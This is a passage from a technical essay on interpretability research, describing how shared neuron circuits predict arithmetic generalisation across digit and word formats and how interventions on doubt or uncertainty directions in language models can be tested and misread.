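Another approach is to start from a behaviour and look for the parts of the model that produce it. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (De Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on the same 2,000 addition and subtraction problems, written in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. Median accuracy was 87% with digits, 36% in English, 18% in Spanish and 7% in Italian.

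To find the neurons responsible, they compared each problem with a version that swapped plus and minus, such as 44 + 22 and 44 − 22. They recorded the model's own answer to each, right or wrong, and measured how strongly it preferred the first answer to the second. Patching every neuron separately would take too long, so they used an approximation called attribution patching:

score = (activity on original − activity on swapped version) × slope

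The slope is how fast the preference changes with the neuron's activity. If the activity is 3 on the original and 1 on the swapped version, and the slope is 0.02, the score is 0.04. The researchers treated the 1% of neurons with the highest average scores as the circuit for a format. They confirmed the main result by actually patching the neurons in the circuit for digits.

The overlap between that circuit and the circuit for words (neurons in both, divided by neurons in either) averaged 0.145 for English, 0.078 for Spanish and 0.069 for Italian. Two random selections of 1% of the neurons would have an overlap of about 0.005. An overlap of 0.145 means about a quarter of the neurons in the English circuit were also in the circuit for digits. Models with more overlap were more accurate in English (r = 0.75) and Spanish (r = 0.58), but the correlation for Italian could have been due to chance.

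The circuit also helped predict which individual problems a model would solve. The model's answer was almost always wrong when a problem written in words barely engaged the circuit for digits. The answer was more likely to be right if the problem did engage the circuit, but it could still be wrong for other reasons.

De Varda and colleagues compared this measure with confidence and with trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B. The probes had learned to predict correctness from problems in digits, so using them on problems in words was a test of transfer. These are the shares of the variation in correctness that the analysis attributed to the circuit and to next-token entropy:

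| Format | Use of the circuit for digits | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|
| English | 11.0% | 11.9% |
| Spanish | 5.3% | 20.4% |
| Italian | 6.0% | 11.1% |

The circuit measure matched or beat both probes in every format, without any labels. It remained a significant predictor when the analysis included the probes, entropy and the average probability of the answer's tokens, so those measures do not capture everything that predicts an arithmetic error. But entropy predicted errors at least as well as the circuit measure in English and clearly better in the other languages, which again makes uncertainty a strong candidate for the signal that transfers.

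A circuit that calculates an answer is also different from one that assesses whether the answer has support. To study the second kind, researchers could ask a model whether it is sure of an answer, measure its preference for "yes" over "no", and use the same method to find the neurons behind that preference, once for entities and once for mathematics. An overlap far above 0.005 would suggest that the model uses some of the same neurons to express doubt in both domains.

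In a similar study of entities, Ferrando and colleagues turned up the unknown-entity feature and asked the model whether it knew a real entity. The model then favoured "yes" less strongly. But without steering, it favoured "yes" even for entities it didn't know, so its replies to such questions are an imperfect measure of doubt.

### Why an intervention might have no effect

If changing the entity signal had no effect on mathematics, the model might still represent lack of support in both domains. Later layers might not use the representation, as seems to happen with the truth directions in Ghosh's study. Or either of two pathways might be enough to make the model doubt an answer, in which case suppressing only one would change nothing.

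Models seem to have such backups for recalling facts. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that models recall facts through several paths. This doesn't show that models also express doubt through several paths, but an experiment that suppresses only one direction should allow for that possibility.

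Backup pathways matter less for steering, which adds a signal, but steering can fail if it is applied too late in the model. Obeso and colleagues' probe reads layer 30 of 32 in the smaller Llama model. Steering there leaves only two layers to process the added signal before the model outputs the next token. Ferrando and colleagues' entity features were clearest around layer 9 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B. A fair test on mathematics would therefore also fit the entity direction at several earlier layers and steer with it there.

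The model also needs some way to express the signal. A base model that was never trained to decline questions or correct itself might represent that an answer lacks support and still continue with the most likely text.

### Why an effect does not identify the signal

A successful intervention shows that something along the chosen direction affects the output, but the researcher still has to work out what it is. Gao and colleagues selected neurons that predicted hallucinations and found that the same neurons affected whether the model helped with harmful requests. When Patel and colleagues suppressed the mixed features, the model's confidence changed much more than its accuracy.

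An intervention may also affect two domains for a trivial reason. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the word "John" when the model has to name either the writer of the fourth Gospel or the password-cracking program John the Ripper. The two facts share only that word, but suppressing the neuron could affect both answers. Someone who saw only those effects might think that the model represents the two facts in a similar way.

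A direction that makes a model express doubt about both invented names and wrong calculations could do so just by promoting words like "however" or "unfortunately". Researchers can check this by computing which tokens the direction makes more likely, as Ferrando and colleagues did for their feature linked to unknown information. If most of them are hedging words, the direction may affect only how the model phrases its answer.

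Patching between runs can narrow the possibilities further. Suppose a model solves 17 × 24 once with a calculator's output in the prompt and once without it. The numbers are equally familiar in both runs, but the calculator's output adds support for the answer. If the component along the entity direction differs between the runs, and copying only that component changes how likely the model is to express doubt about its answer, familiarity with the numbers can't explain the change.

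The direction could encode either lack of support or uncertainty, because the calculator's output both supports the answer and makes the model more certain of it. To tell which, the researcher needs an answer that is well supported but uncertain, such as the model's choice when asked for any prime number below 30. Copying the component along the direction from this run into a confident, correct calculation should make the model doubt the calculation if the direction encodes uncertainty, but not if it encodes lack of support.
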